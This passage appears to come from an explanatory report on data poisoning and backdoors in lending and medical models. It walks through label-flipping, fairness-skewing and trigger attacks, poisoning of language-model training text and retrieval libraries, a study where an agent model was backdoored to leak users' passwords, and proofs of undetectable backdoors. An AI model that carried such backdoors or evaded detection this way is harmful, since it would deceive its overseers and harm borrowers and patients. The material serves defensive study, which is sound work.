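BayesClean does not require an estimate of the poisoned share or a set of trusted records. Users still have to choose how far a record may lie from the prediction, but the researchers used the same limits for every dataset, including one of Lending Club loans. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences once poisoned records exceeded roughly 20–30% of the data, and was competitive at lower shares. Results were weaker for neural networks, where the defences, including BayesClean, sometimes increased the error.

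The high shares of poisoned data in these tests are plausible for the researchers' main example, networks of identical sensors that an attacker can take over together. They are less plausible at a bank, where 20% of a million loan records would be 200,000. A lender that bought much of its training data from one outside firm could face that many poisoned records, but a single insider or a few false applicants would produce far fewer. BayesClean has no clear advantage over the older methods against these smaller attacks.

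### Models that answer yes or no

Most decisions about default or disease start from a yes-or-no question. Logistic regression is the closest equivalent to linear regression that suits such questions. The nested problem stays the same, but L and W now penalise the model for giving a low probability to what happened. A borrower who defaulted adds much more to the loss if the model had put the risk at 4% than if it had put it at 60%.

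Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tested this on eight datasets. On breast biopsy data, 5% poisoning lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and 20% lowered it by about 10. On a dataset of spam emails, 5% lowered it by 26 points. Poisoning made almost no difference to a model that predicted whether the stock market would rise or fall, but the clean model was right only 51% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose.

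These differences make it risky to apply a figure from one field to another. The researchers suggest several explanations, such as how confident the clean model was in its answers, but say their experiments do not establish a general rule. None of the eight datasets concerned lending. Their attacker could invent combinations of inputs that no real patient or customer would have, so a hospital that checks new records for plausibility might be harmed less.

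### Decision trees

Lenders also use models built from decision trees, such as random forests and gradient boosting. A tree sorts cases through a series of questions. The first might be whether a borrower's debt exceeds 40% of income, and the next whether the borrower has missed a payment. During training, the algorithm tries many questions and keeps the one that best separates defaults from repaid loans. It then does the same within each branch.

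The attacker's calculation for linear regression does not work on decision trees. A small change to one record usually leaves every question in the tree the same, but a slightly larger change can suddenly replace one, so the attacker has no smooth slope to follow. Trying every combination is also impractical, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 records out of 1,000.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) describes a workable attack that changes one label at a time, always choosing a change that does a lot of damage. To save time, it rebuilds only the part of the tree that the change affects. The attacker knows all the training data and the training method but can alter only labels.

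The table gives their results with 10% of the labels changed. The score is F1, which combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of cases it flags that are true. A perfect model scores 1. The researchers also tried two defences. One compares each record with its most similar neighbours and changes its label if most of them have a different one. The other trains many models on small parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

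| Dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | With neighbour check | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Spam email | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Both defences helped in every case, but only the breast cancer model recovered almost fully. Its data are unusually easy to classify; a decision tree with a single split scores 0.95. When two groups are that far apart, a false label is surrounded by true ones, which makes it easy to correct.

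Loan data are rarely so tidy, and the neighbour check could do harm there. If 4% of borrowers default, most people who resemble a defaulter will have repaid. The check could then relabel many genuine defaults as repaid loans, and the lender would underestimate its risk even without an attacker. This is a prediction, since Calzavara and colleagues did not use credit data, but a lender could easily test it by counting how many known defaults the check relabels.

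The percentages in these studies are also misleading when outcomes are rare. If 400 of 10,000 loans defaulted, relabelling 200 of the defaults as repaid changes only 2% of the records but halves the apparent default rate. Fraud models have the same weakness because most transactions are legitimate. Zeng and colleagues list random label corruption among the attacks that increase losses from misclassified fraud.

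Less careful label changes may barely affect a random forest's overall performance. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* describes a stroke prediction test in which researchers changed 25 labels so that two-year-olds appeared to be at risk. The random forest performed almost as well as before, and the other two models only slightly worse. However, the methods that explain the models' predictions ranked the inputs differently. In one ranking, gender replaced body mass index as the second most important. A doctor who relied on such explanations could be misled about why the model considered a patient at risk.

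Gradient boosting is harder to judge. It builds trees in sequence, training each one to reduce the errors of those before it, so later trees may be fitted largely to false labels. *A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks* (2025) compared a random forest with two boosting methods, AdaBoost and XGBoost, and found that carefully chosen label changes did the most damage. AdaBoost was the most vulnerable, with its score falling to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That fits the concern about boosting, but AdaBoost is an older method than the gradient boosting now common in models of default. Calzavara and colleagues left gradient-boosted trees to future work, so their figures for random forests are not evidence that a lender's boosted model is safe.

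## Poisoning aimed at a group, a topic or a hidden trigger

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's average accuracy, so its developers have some chance of noticing. An attacker who spoils only a few kinds of decision is harder to catch. If a model gets worse for one group and stays the same for everyone else, then:

fall in overall accuracy = group's share of all cases × fall in accuracy within the group

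If 5% of a lender's applicants are self-employed and poisoning cuts the model's accuracy for them from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points. A drop that small could easily be mistaken for the normal difference between two versions of a model.

The same arithmetic applies to topics and triggers. A language model that gives false answers about one vaccine will do about as well as before on an exam that hardly mentions that vaccine. A backdoor affects only cases that contain the trigger, so if no test case contains it, the test score will probably barely fall.

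### Turning a lender against one group

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, explain how poisoning can make a model unfair, using a simple method called naive Bayes. For each possible outcome, the model multiplies several shares together:

score = share of past cases with that outcome × share of those cases in the applicant's group × share of those cases with each of the applicant's other features

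It then predicts the outcome with the higher score. The method is "naive" because it treats the features as unrelated to each other once the outcome is known.

Imagine a lender with records of 1,000 repaid loans and 1,000 defaults. Each set includes 100 self-employed borrowers, so being self-employed tells the model nothing. The only other input is whether the borrower has ever missed a payment. In both groups, 80% of the people who repaid had a spotless record, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. A self-employed applicant with a spotless record gets these scores:

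- repay: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.040
- default: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.020

The model predicts that she will repay. Now an attacker adds 150 false records of self-employed people who defaulted and 150 of salaried people who repaid, all with payment histories typical of their outcome. The two outcomes are still equally common, and a spotless record is still as good a sign as before. But 250 of the 1,150 defaulters are now self-employed, compared with 100 of the 1,150 people who repaid. The same applicant's scores become:

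- repay: 0.5 × 0.087 × 0.8 = 0.035
- default: 0.5 × 0.217 × 0.4 = 0.043

The model now rejects every self-employed applicant, including those who have never missed a payment. Its decisions about salaried applicants do not change. Among the 2,000 honest borrowers, the approval rate for the self-employed falls from 60% to zero, while accuracy falls only from 70% to 68%. The drop in accuracy is small partly because the model now also rejects 40 self-employed people who had never missed a payment but later defaulted.

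Chan and Tong prove that an attacker who can add unlimited records, chosen so that the other features stop being informative, can make a naive Bayes model decide by group alone. No real attacker has unlimited records, so Chan and Tong's experiments are a better guide to the danger.

The experiments used three datasets: 800 German credit records, 1,500 records on drug use, and 5,771 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They measured unfairness between men and women in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a given outcome for men and for women. The error gap compares only men and women whose true outcome was the same, such as those who all repaid their loans. It is the larger of the differences for the two true outcomes.

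The table shows how the German credit results changed when the attacker added as many false records as there were honest ones. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 | +27.3 | +45.3 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 | +78.2 | +82.8 |
| Decision tree | −21.5 | +63.7 | +76.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 | +15.2 | +32.4 |

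These results show neither the small fraction of added records nor the largely preserved performance that Chan and Tong describe. About 70% of the German records have the same outcome, so a lender could be right about 70% of the time by predicting that outcome for everyone. After the attack, the naive Bayes model would be right at most 59% of the time, even if it had started out perfect, so any lender that tested it would reject it.

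On these datasets, a model could not be extremely unfair without losing accuracy. Based on the group sizes and outcome rates that Chan and Tong give, a model that decided by gender alone would be right about 62% of the time on the German data, 59% on the drug data and 51% on COMPAS. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to settle for a smaller gap between genders.

The best evidence that this can work comes from an older attack that Chan and Tong ran for comparison, in a version that favours accuracy. Against logistic regression on the COMPAS data, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, raised the outcome gap by 15.5 points and raised the error gap by 33.6. Against logistic regression on the German data, it made both gaps slightly smaller. So an attacker can sometimes make a model much less fair with almost no loss of accuracy, but not reliably.

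In a bank, a successful attack would reduce approvals for one kind of customer while the loan book as a whole performed normally. The bank would reject some applicants with good payment histories, and staff might blame the fall on a riskier market. Chan and Tong point out that the attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the affected group. For example, a lender that compares approval rates for men and women could still miss a fall among the self-employed.

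Their models also took gender as a direct input, which US lenders may not use in credit decisions. An attacker would have to use inputs associated with gender, such as occupation, which would probably weaken the effect. Lenders may use self-employment as an input, so the electrician's group would be an easier target.

### Hidden triggers in images

To create a backdoor, an attacker gives some training cases the same unusual feature and the same false label. Training links the feature to the label because this reduces the model's errors on those cases. Unaltered cases lack the feature, so the link barely affects them. When a new case contains the feature, the model can assign it the attacker's label regardless of everything else in the case.

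*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested hidden triggers on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. The poisoned models gave the attacker's chosen label to between 96.7% and 100% of the pictures with a trigger. With 5% of the digits poisoned, logistic regression gave that label to 98.6% of triggered pictures, while its accuracy on clean ones stayed at about 90%. On the clothing pictures, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, at 20% poisoning.

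These success rates are not reliable estimates for X-rays. Digits and clothes are simple shapes on plain backgrounds, so a model easily learns an added mark. Scans vary much more, and many already contain labels, wires or implants. The results are more useful as a warning about simple models such as logistic regression, which lenders also use. But a credit file has far fewer inputs than a picture, which leaves less room for an inconspicuous trigger.

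Poisoning may be easier when one outcome is rare, as cancer is in screening and default is in lending. *RPP* (2026) reports preliminary results in which poisoning 0.3% of a very unbalanced dataset gave a backdoor success rate above 95%. That would be 300 images in a set of 100,000 scans. In the same study, attacks worked less well when the trigger was also very small, so an attacker who alters few records may need a more noticeable mark.

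Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out this trade-off mathematically. They define the strength of a trigger by how far it shifts the inputs. For a backdoor to reach a given success rate when few records are poisoned, the required strength grows as follows:

- linear model: strength ∝ 1 / (poisoned share)^(1/2)
- model that learns its own features: strength ∝ 1 / (poisoned share)^(1/4)

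An attacker who cuts the poisoned share of the training data to a hundredth needs a trigger 10 times as strong against a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against a model that learns its own features, as neural networks do. This is because such a model can develop an internal detector for the trigger, whereas a linear model can only tilt its existing boundary between the two outcomes.

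In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean data shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so halving the share cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. A small attack is therefore very hard to detect from an accuracy figure.

The result is mildly reassuring for a lender with a simple scoring model. An attacker who controls few records would need a conspicuous trigger, such as an income far outside the normal range, and an ordinary check on new applications might reject it. The theory assumes an idealised model and data that follow a bell curve, though experiments on image datasets showed the same difference between the two kinds of learning. The theory does not cover the boosted decision trees that many lenders use.

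### Triggers in clinical notes

Hospitals also use language models to make predictions from doctors' notes. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) presents BadCLM, an attack on such models. The attacker inserts a short string of letters, such as "cf", into some of the training notes and changes the labels on those notes. The trained model classifies ordinary notes correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a note contains the string.

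BadCLM also interferes with training. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much weight each word gets when they process the others. Lyu had found that attention in backdoored models tends to shift towards the trigger, and BadCLM strengthens this shift. The attacker therefore needs to control the training process as well as the notes. A dishonest software supplier could have that control, but a clerk who can only edit records would not, so BadCLM is weak evidence of what the clerk could achieve.

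A backdoor trigger could also appear in medical notes by accident. Doctors commonly write "CF" for cystic fibrosis, so if a model treats capital and lowercase letters the same, the trigger "cf" could cause wrong predictions for patients with the disease. A hospital might mistake these errors for an ordinary bias against one diagnosis.

### False claims about a medical topic

Unlike a backdoor, false claims about a medical topic need no trigger, because patients and doctors will ask about the topic anyway. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

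The baseline was a model trained in the same way on the original text. This is the right comparison because a model trained on web text can pick up harmful claims that nobody planted. The finding is therefore an increase in harmful answers over that baseline. The 0.001% figure is the share of false text in the training data, not the share of answers that became harmful.

According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the smaller models had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 31.4 billion tokens, while the larger ones had 4 billion parameters and learned from 104.7 billion tokens. For the larger models, 0.001% of the training data is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 fake articles of the average length the researchers used. They had a commercial chatbot write 50,000 such articles for less than $100, so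 1,700 would cost under $4.

The researchers gave the models short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand for harm. The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on standard tests, including questions from medical licensing exams.

This is partly because a small group of questions has little effect on an overall score. One of the tests, MedQA, had 1,273 English questions in the set used. If ten of them concerned a poisoned topic and the model went from right to wrong on all ten, its score would fall by less than 0.8 percentage points. A model may also pick the correct option from a list even when it would write something false in an open-ended answer.

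These were small models that only continued a piece of text. Developers train commercial chatbots further, which might remove some of the false claims or leave them in place. The experiment shows that false text can affect the first stage of training, but not that it would reach patients through a finished product.

### A filter for harmful answers

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It compares them with a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the relationships between them. The version they chose has 21,706 terms and 416,302 relationships, drawn from published medical research. The filter works in three steps:

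1. A language model, GPT-4, breaks an answer into simple claims, each with two terms and a relationship, such as "metformin, treats, diabetes".
2. A second model matches the terms to the closest ones in the graph.
3. The filter looks for the claimed relationship in the graph, and treats the claim as suspect if it is missing.

Alber and colleagues report that this caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

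The false alarms could be a much bigger problem in a hospital, where most answers are presumably harmless. If half of the test passages were harmful, the reported figures would mean that the filter flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 100 out of 10,000 answers were harmful, the filter would catch 92 of them but raise over 2,200 false alarms, so only about one warning in 25 would be correct. A doctor who got that many false alarms might soon ignore all the warnings.

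The filter also depends heavily on the graph it uses. A graph from the US National Institutes of Health contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships the researchers checked. Any graph can also lag behind medicine, so the filter may flag a correct statement about a new treatment. Still, the filter has an advantage over inspecting training data, because it works the same way whether a false claim came from an attacker, an honest mistake on the web or the model itself.

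### Poisoning a medical reference library

Some medical systems look up similar past cases before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Planting false records among those cases can produce the same pattern of good results on average but bad results for individual patients, although it is not data poisoning in the strict sense.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested five language models that can read images, including GPT-5 and a specialised medical model. The models drew on libraries of X-rays or tissue images paired with text. The attacker, who did not know what users would ask, added 40 altered images with misleading text, less than 1% of each library. The attack cut average performance across the models and tasks by 8.78%.

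Some effects were much larger than that average. In one test, GPT-4o had to identify tissue types in images from bowel cancer patients. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, it scored 47 without a library and 93 with a clean one. With a poisoned library, it scored 78 or 71, depending on the search software, but when the search retrieved a poisoned record, the score was 0.

A hospital that compared the system with and without its library would therefore conclude that the library still helped after the attack. That would be true on average, but patients whose scans matched a poisoned record would get answers no better than guesses.

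The false text contained subtle errors, such as describing an acute finding as chronic or recommending a follow-up in six months instead of an immediate scan. The researchers made the errors subtle because models often rejected blatant ones that conflicted with their medical knowledge. Three simple filters, which checked for unusual images, unusual text and mismatches between the two, made little difference to how often the search retrieved poisoned records.

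The broad result is convincing, although some of the detailed results are noisier than the average suggests. In a few cases, a model with a poisoned library scored higher than the average for clean libraries, probably because that average combined scores from different search programs.

### Does a fixed number of bad records suffice?

Adding more honest data does not always dilute an attack, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

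With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. With 100 poisoned documents, no attack succeeded.

The researchers also tested a more serious behaviour than producing gibberish, which is fairly harmless and easy to notice. They trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model.

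Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that make a chatbot safe to use. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned examples.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide a partial answer in *SilentCall*. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks on a computer and trained it to send out the user's passwords and keys once the date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data. But the attack never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

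The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because one counts web-style documents and the other counts conversations. The newer study also varied the amount of clean data only about fourfold, so it is much weaker evidence that the threshold stays fixed as datasets grow. In four runs that differed only in their random starting point, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so an attacker who supplied about 1,000 examples could not be sure of the result.

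### Why groups and topics differ from triggers

A fixed number of poisoned documents could plausibly be enough to plant a rare trigger because clean data contain almost no examples of it. Adding a million clean documents does not change this if none of them contains the trigger phrase, since the poisoned documents are still the model's only evidence of what should follow it.

This reasoning fails for a group of borrowers. In the naive Bayes example, the attacker needed more than 100 false defaults to outweigh a spotless record because there were 100 genuine self-employed defaulters. With ten times as many honest records of every kind, the attacker would need more than 1,000. Similarly, relabelling 80 repaid loans raised the electrician's estimated risk from 4% to 12% when the lender had records on 1,000 self-employed borrowers, but would raise it only to 4.8% if the lender had records on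 10,000.

Medical topics probably fall somewhere in between. Training text contains a great deal of accurate material about a common vaccine to counter a false claim, but it may contain little about an obscure drug and none about an invented disease such as bixonimania. Alber and colleagues measured their poison as a share of the training text, so their main result leaves open whether a fixed number of poisoned articles would work as well in a much larger collection.

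In Seddik and Seddik's theory, the success of a trigger attack depends on both the poisoned share of the data and the strength of the trigger. If the honest data grow 100-fold and the number of poisoned records stays the same, the trigger has to become about 3.2 times as strong to keep the attack equally effective, or 10 times in a linear model. Seddik and Seddik describe the theory as consistent with the language-model results, and it does explain why small shares can be enough. But it also predicts that even with a trigger, an attacker who can't make it stronger will need more poisoned records as the dataset grows.

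### The claim about clinical imaging

Abtahi and colleagues make the broadest version of the claim, concluding that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of how much data it learns from, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Their paper combines a structured review of research from 2019 to 2025 with threat modelling. They selected 41 studies for rigour and relevance to health care, then used the results to construct the eight hypothetical attacks. They ran no attacks themselves, and their estimates of patient harm and detection times are based on expert judgement.

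For imaging, they state that poisoning a neural network takes about 200 to 400 samples, whether it is trained on 10,000 images or a million. Their source is BadNets, a 2019 paper with experiments on handwritten digits and road signs. It shows that backdoors work in image models, but it did not test medical scans across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. For vision transformers, they cite a 2018 paper, although researchers introduced this type of image model two years later.

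The evidence for language models that write clinical notes and suggest diagnoses is also indirect. Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of poisoned training instructions. According to Souly and colleagues, that study used 100 examples to make a general language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A small number of examples did change the model's behavior, but that change is very different from a wrong diagnosis.

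Abtahi and colleagues' explanation for the fixed number is also incomplete. They note that training usually goes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples amount to 750 to 1,250 exposures. But clean images are repeated just as often, so repetition alone cannot explain why clean data would fail to dilute the poison.

Abtahi and colleagues draw their strongest support for a fixed number of poisoned samples from Souly and colleagues, who studied text. They acknowledge that the finding may not hold for models with more than 100 billion parameters. Applying it to scans requires at least as much caution, because an image model learns a different task from different data.

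The review's opening example of missed lung cancers shows where the claim is most doubtful. If the 250 bad images all carried the same artificial mark, a backdoor might work even among a million scans, though the model would miss cancers only on scans with that mark. If the images had no such mark and showed tumours in one demographic group with the label "clear", correctly labelled images from the same group would contradict them. With 2,000 correctly labelled cancers from that group, the false labels would make up only 11% of its cancer images, and the model would probably still learn to recognise the disease. With only 200, the false labels would outnumber the true ones. A hospital assessing this risk should count how many confirmed cancers it has from each group, because the size of the full dataset is a poor measure of it.

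## Why a poisoned model can pass its tests

A bank or hospital may reason that a model passed its held-out test, so it is sound. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The test data are clean.
- The test data contain the kinds of case on which the model fails.
- Someone knows the true outcome of every test case.

A poisoned model can pass if any one of these is false.

### False records in the test data

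If an attacker falsifies records before the developers set some aside for testing, the training data and test data will contain roughly the same share of false records.

In the example of the lender with records on 1,000 self-employed borrowers, an attacker changed 80 of the 960 repaid loans to defaults. If the lender trains a model on 800 of these records and tests it on the other 200, the test records will include, on average, 8 real defaults and 16 false ones. The poisoned model predicts a default rate of 12%, which matches the 24 defaults recorded among the 200 test loans. A model trained on the correct records would predict 4% and appear to badly underestimate the risk, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the poisoned one.

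A backdoor can raise a model's test score in the same way. If some test scans carry both the trigger and a false "clear" label, the test counts each wrong "clear" answer on those scans as correct.

Ordinary data checks may miss poisoned records. Abtahi argues that hospitals' quality monitoring looks for accidental mislabelling and technical faults, so carefully made false records can get through. Test data from another source would help if the attacker could not alter it. For example, an insider at one hospital probably cannot change another hospital's biopsy results. Two lenders that use the same credit bureau are less protected, because both may receive the same false entry.

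### Failures that a clean test misses

Now suppose that every test record is correct. A backdoor whose trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases will still usually escape a test on 1,000 random cases:

chance of meeting the trigger at least once = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The tester would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including a triggered one. Even then, a single triggered case would add only one error. A model that is 95% accurate already makes about 50 errors in every 1,000 cases, so someone would have to notice that the extra one was unusual. If the attacker chose a trigger that never occurs naturally, a random test of any size would miss it.

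A failure that affects a whole group is easier to find, but only if the hospital checks the model's results for that group separately. For example, a programme might screen 50,000 people, of whom 300 have cancer, using a model that normally has a sensitivity of 90%. Poisoning cuts the sensitivity to 60% in a group with 30 of the cancers and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

The number of cancers a model finds also varies by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation:

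standard deviation = √(cancers × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity))

| | Everyone screened | Affected group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 300 | 30 |
| Expected number found before poisoning | 270 | 27 |
| Expected number found after poisoning | 261 | 18 |
| Extra misses | 9 | 9 |
| Standard deviation before poisoning | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Extra misses, in standard deviations | 1.7 | 5.5 |

Across the whole programme, sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%. Chance would produce a drop at least that large in about one in 20 tests, so a hospital could reasonably ignore it. Chance would produce a result like the group's in only about one in 65,000 tests. A hospital that checked 100 groups would still very rarely see such a result by chance, but it can check only the groups that its records identify.

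### Applicants whom the lender never sees again

The screening calculation assumes that the hospital knows about all 300 cancers, including the ones the model missed. Real records are often less complete, because the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that person. Defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all defendants.

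*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in lending. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Its loan officers had made all the past decisions. If the model would refuse someone an officer had approved, the company could look up whether that person repaid. But it had no repayment records for applicants the officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the model would be right to approve them.

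Suppose officers refused 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would approve 100 of those 300. All 100 might have repaid, or none might have. D'Amour explains that, without further assumptions, such past decisions can only give upper and lower limits on the model's error. The gap between these limits grows with the share of applicants the officers refused but the model would accept.

Before a lender starts to use a poisoned model, it has repayment records for many self-employed people whom its officers approved. If those records are correct, testing the model on them can reveal that it wrongly rejects such people. But the lender can learn little from the same test about bad risks whom the officers turned down and the model would accept.

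After launch, the lender can see only some of the model's errors. It will see the losses when bad risks the model accepted default, but good applicants the model rejected leave no repayment record. Suppose 500 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are self-employed and the poisoned model refuses them all. If the lender's other borrowers still default at a rate of 4%, its loan book looks as healthy as before. D'Amour points out that the errors a lender can see mainly cost the lender money, while those it can't see mainly hurt applicants.

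Retraining can then preserve the damage, because the lender makes no new loans to self-employed people and so gets no new data to contradict the false defaults. Even without an attacker, testing a model only on accepted customers gives a misleading estimate of how well it will judge new applicants, as *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) found in a simulation of repeated lending decisions.

Lakkaraju and colleagues, and more recently *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025), use differences between decision-makers to recover some of the missing information. A lenient loan officer approves some people whom a strict one would refuse, and whether they repay is evidence about similar borrowers. A lender that replaces all its officers with one model and one cutoff loses this source of evidence.

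### Cancers that nobody checks for

Doctors knew about a version of this problem long before machine learning. They are more likely to order a biopsy if an earlier test looks abnormal, so they seldom find out whether patients whose test looked normal have the disease. Statisticians call the resulting distortion in estimates of the test's accuracy verification bias. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, credits early accounts to Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and to Begg and Greenes in 1983.

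Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The test finds 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. Doctors then check everyone who tested positive but only a tenth of those who tested negative, so they discover just 2 of the 20 missed cases. The test appears to have found 80 of 82 cases, a sensitivity of 98%.

The same pattern of checking would hide most of the damage in the poisoned screening programme. Before the attack, doctors would confirm the 27 cancers the model found in the affected group and, on average, discover 0.3 of the 3 it missed. After the attack, they would confirm 18 and discover an average of 1.2 of the 12 it missed. The model's true sensitivity in the group would fall from 90% to 60%, but the sensitivity calculated from the hospital's records would fall only from 99% to 94%.

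The hospital might still notice that it is finding 18 cancers in the group instead of 27, but the number of people who develop cancer also varies from year to year. If those cases arise independently, a count of 27 has a standard deviation of about 5.2, so the fall is only 1.7 standard deviations. Data on the missed cases would make the warning within the group clear, but without that data it is as weak as the warning for the whole programme.

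Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about the patients nobody checked. The method of Begg and Greenes assumes that, among people with the same test result, those whom doctors checked are typical of the rest. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 people who came to an emergency department with chest pain and had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under strain. Only 78 of them had an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries that settled whether they had significant heart disease. The ultrasound's sensitivity was 74% among those 78 patients and 24% after the correction.

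The corrected figure may be too low. Doctors probably ordered angiograms for the patients with normal ultrasounds who worried them most, and those patients would have disease more often than the rest. If we assume nothing about the 409 unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%.

Screening models are especially hard to test because doctors confirm so few missed cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical study of 500 people in which doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if 2 of the 40 have cancer, but 87% if only 1 does. In the paper's simulations, studies of 5,000 people with a tenth checked were about as precise as a fully checked study of 100. A hospital relying on such an estimate could easily mistake the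 effect of poisoning for chance.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

With enough clean cases and complete follow-up, a tester could find most of the failures described so far. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even this testing would miss some backdoors. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on its own held-out data and finds it accurate.

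But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to find a tiny change to any application that makes the model approve the loan. The change might be to the last digits of the amount requested. The company can sell this service to applicants. The bank's random tests do not reveal the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change by accident.

"Undetectable" has two precise meanings in this work. Both concern efficient programs, roughly those whose running time does not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger.

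- **Black-box undetectable:** The tester can submit any application and see the decision, but cannot look inside the model. Without the key, no efficient program can find an application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.
- **White-box undetectable:** The tester can also see the whole model, including its weights. No efficient program can tell whether it came from honest or dishonest training.

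The black-box result applies to any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The white-box result is stronger but covers only two types of simple neural network, both with one hidden layer. For one type, the proof assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. For the other, it assumes that a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network is hard to find. Nobody has proved either assumption, so a fast enough algorithm for either problem could undo the guarantee for that type of neural network.

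In the white-box case, the dishonest company uses the agreed training method and the correct data, but tampers with the random numbers that training uses. The bank could therefore inspect every training record and find nothing wrong. Some further training at the bank might not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a developer can rewrite any neural network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged.

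*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that, in one of the white-box constructions, someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the key holder can. The paper's own backdoor avoids this weakness and works in deeper networks. It is also harder to detect, because even with unlimited computing power, a tester would do only slightly better than guessing.

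This backdoor lets the trainer create pairs of different inputs that the model treats as almost the same. It requires a first layer that compresses the input at random and then stays fixed, and the backdoor's power grows very quickly with the amount of compression. That could matter for a scan with a million pixels, but a credit model with 20 inputs has much less to compress.

### What someone who can alter only data can do

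These proofs concern a dishonest trainer, who has far more control than a records clerk. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that data poisoning probably could not produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing methods can find statistical traces of poisoned records in a trained model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for deciding which inputs count as triggers, and the rule can reach the model only through the labels on the training cases. The argument then runs as follows:

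1. If training on those cases gives the model a working backdoor, the training method has learned the secret rule from the labels.
2. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same method and learn the rule too.
3. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, training cannot learn it either, so the backdoor does not work.

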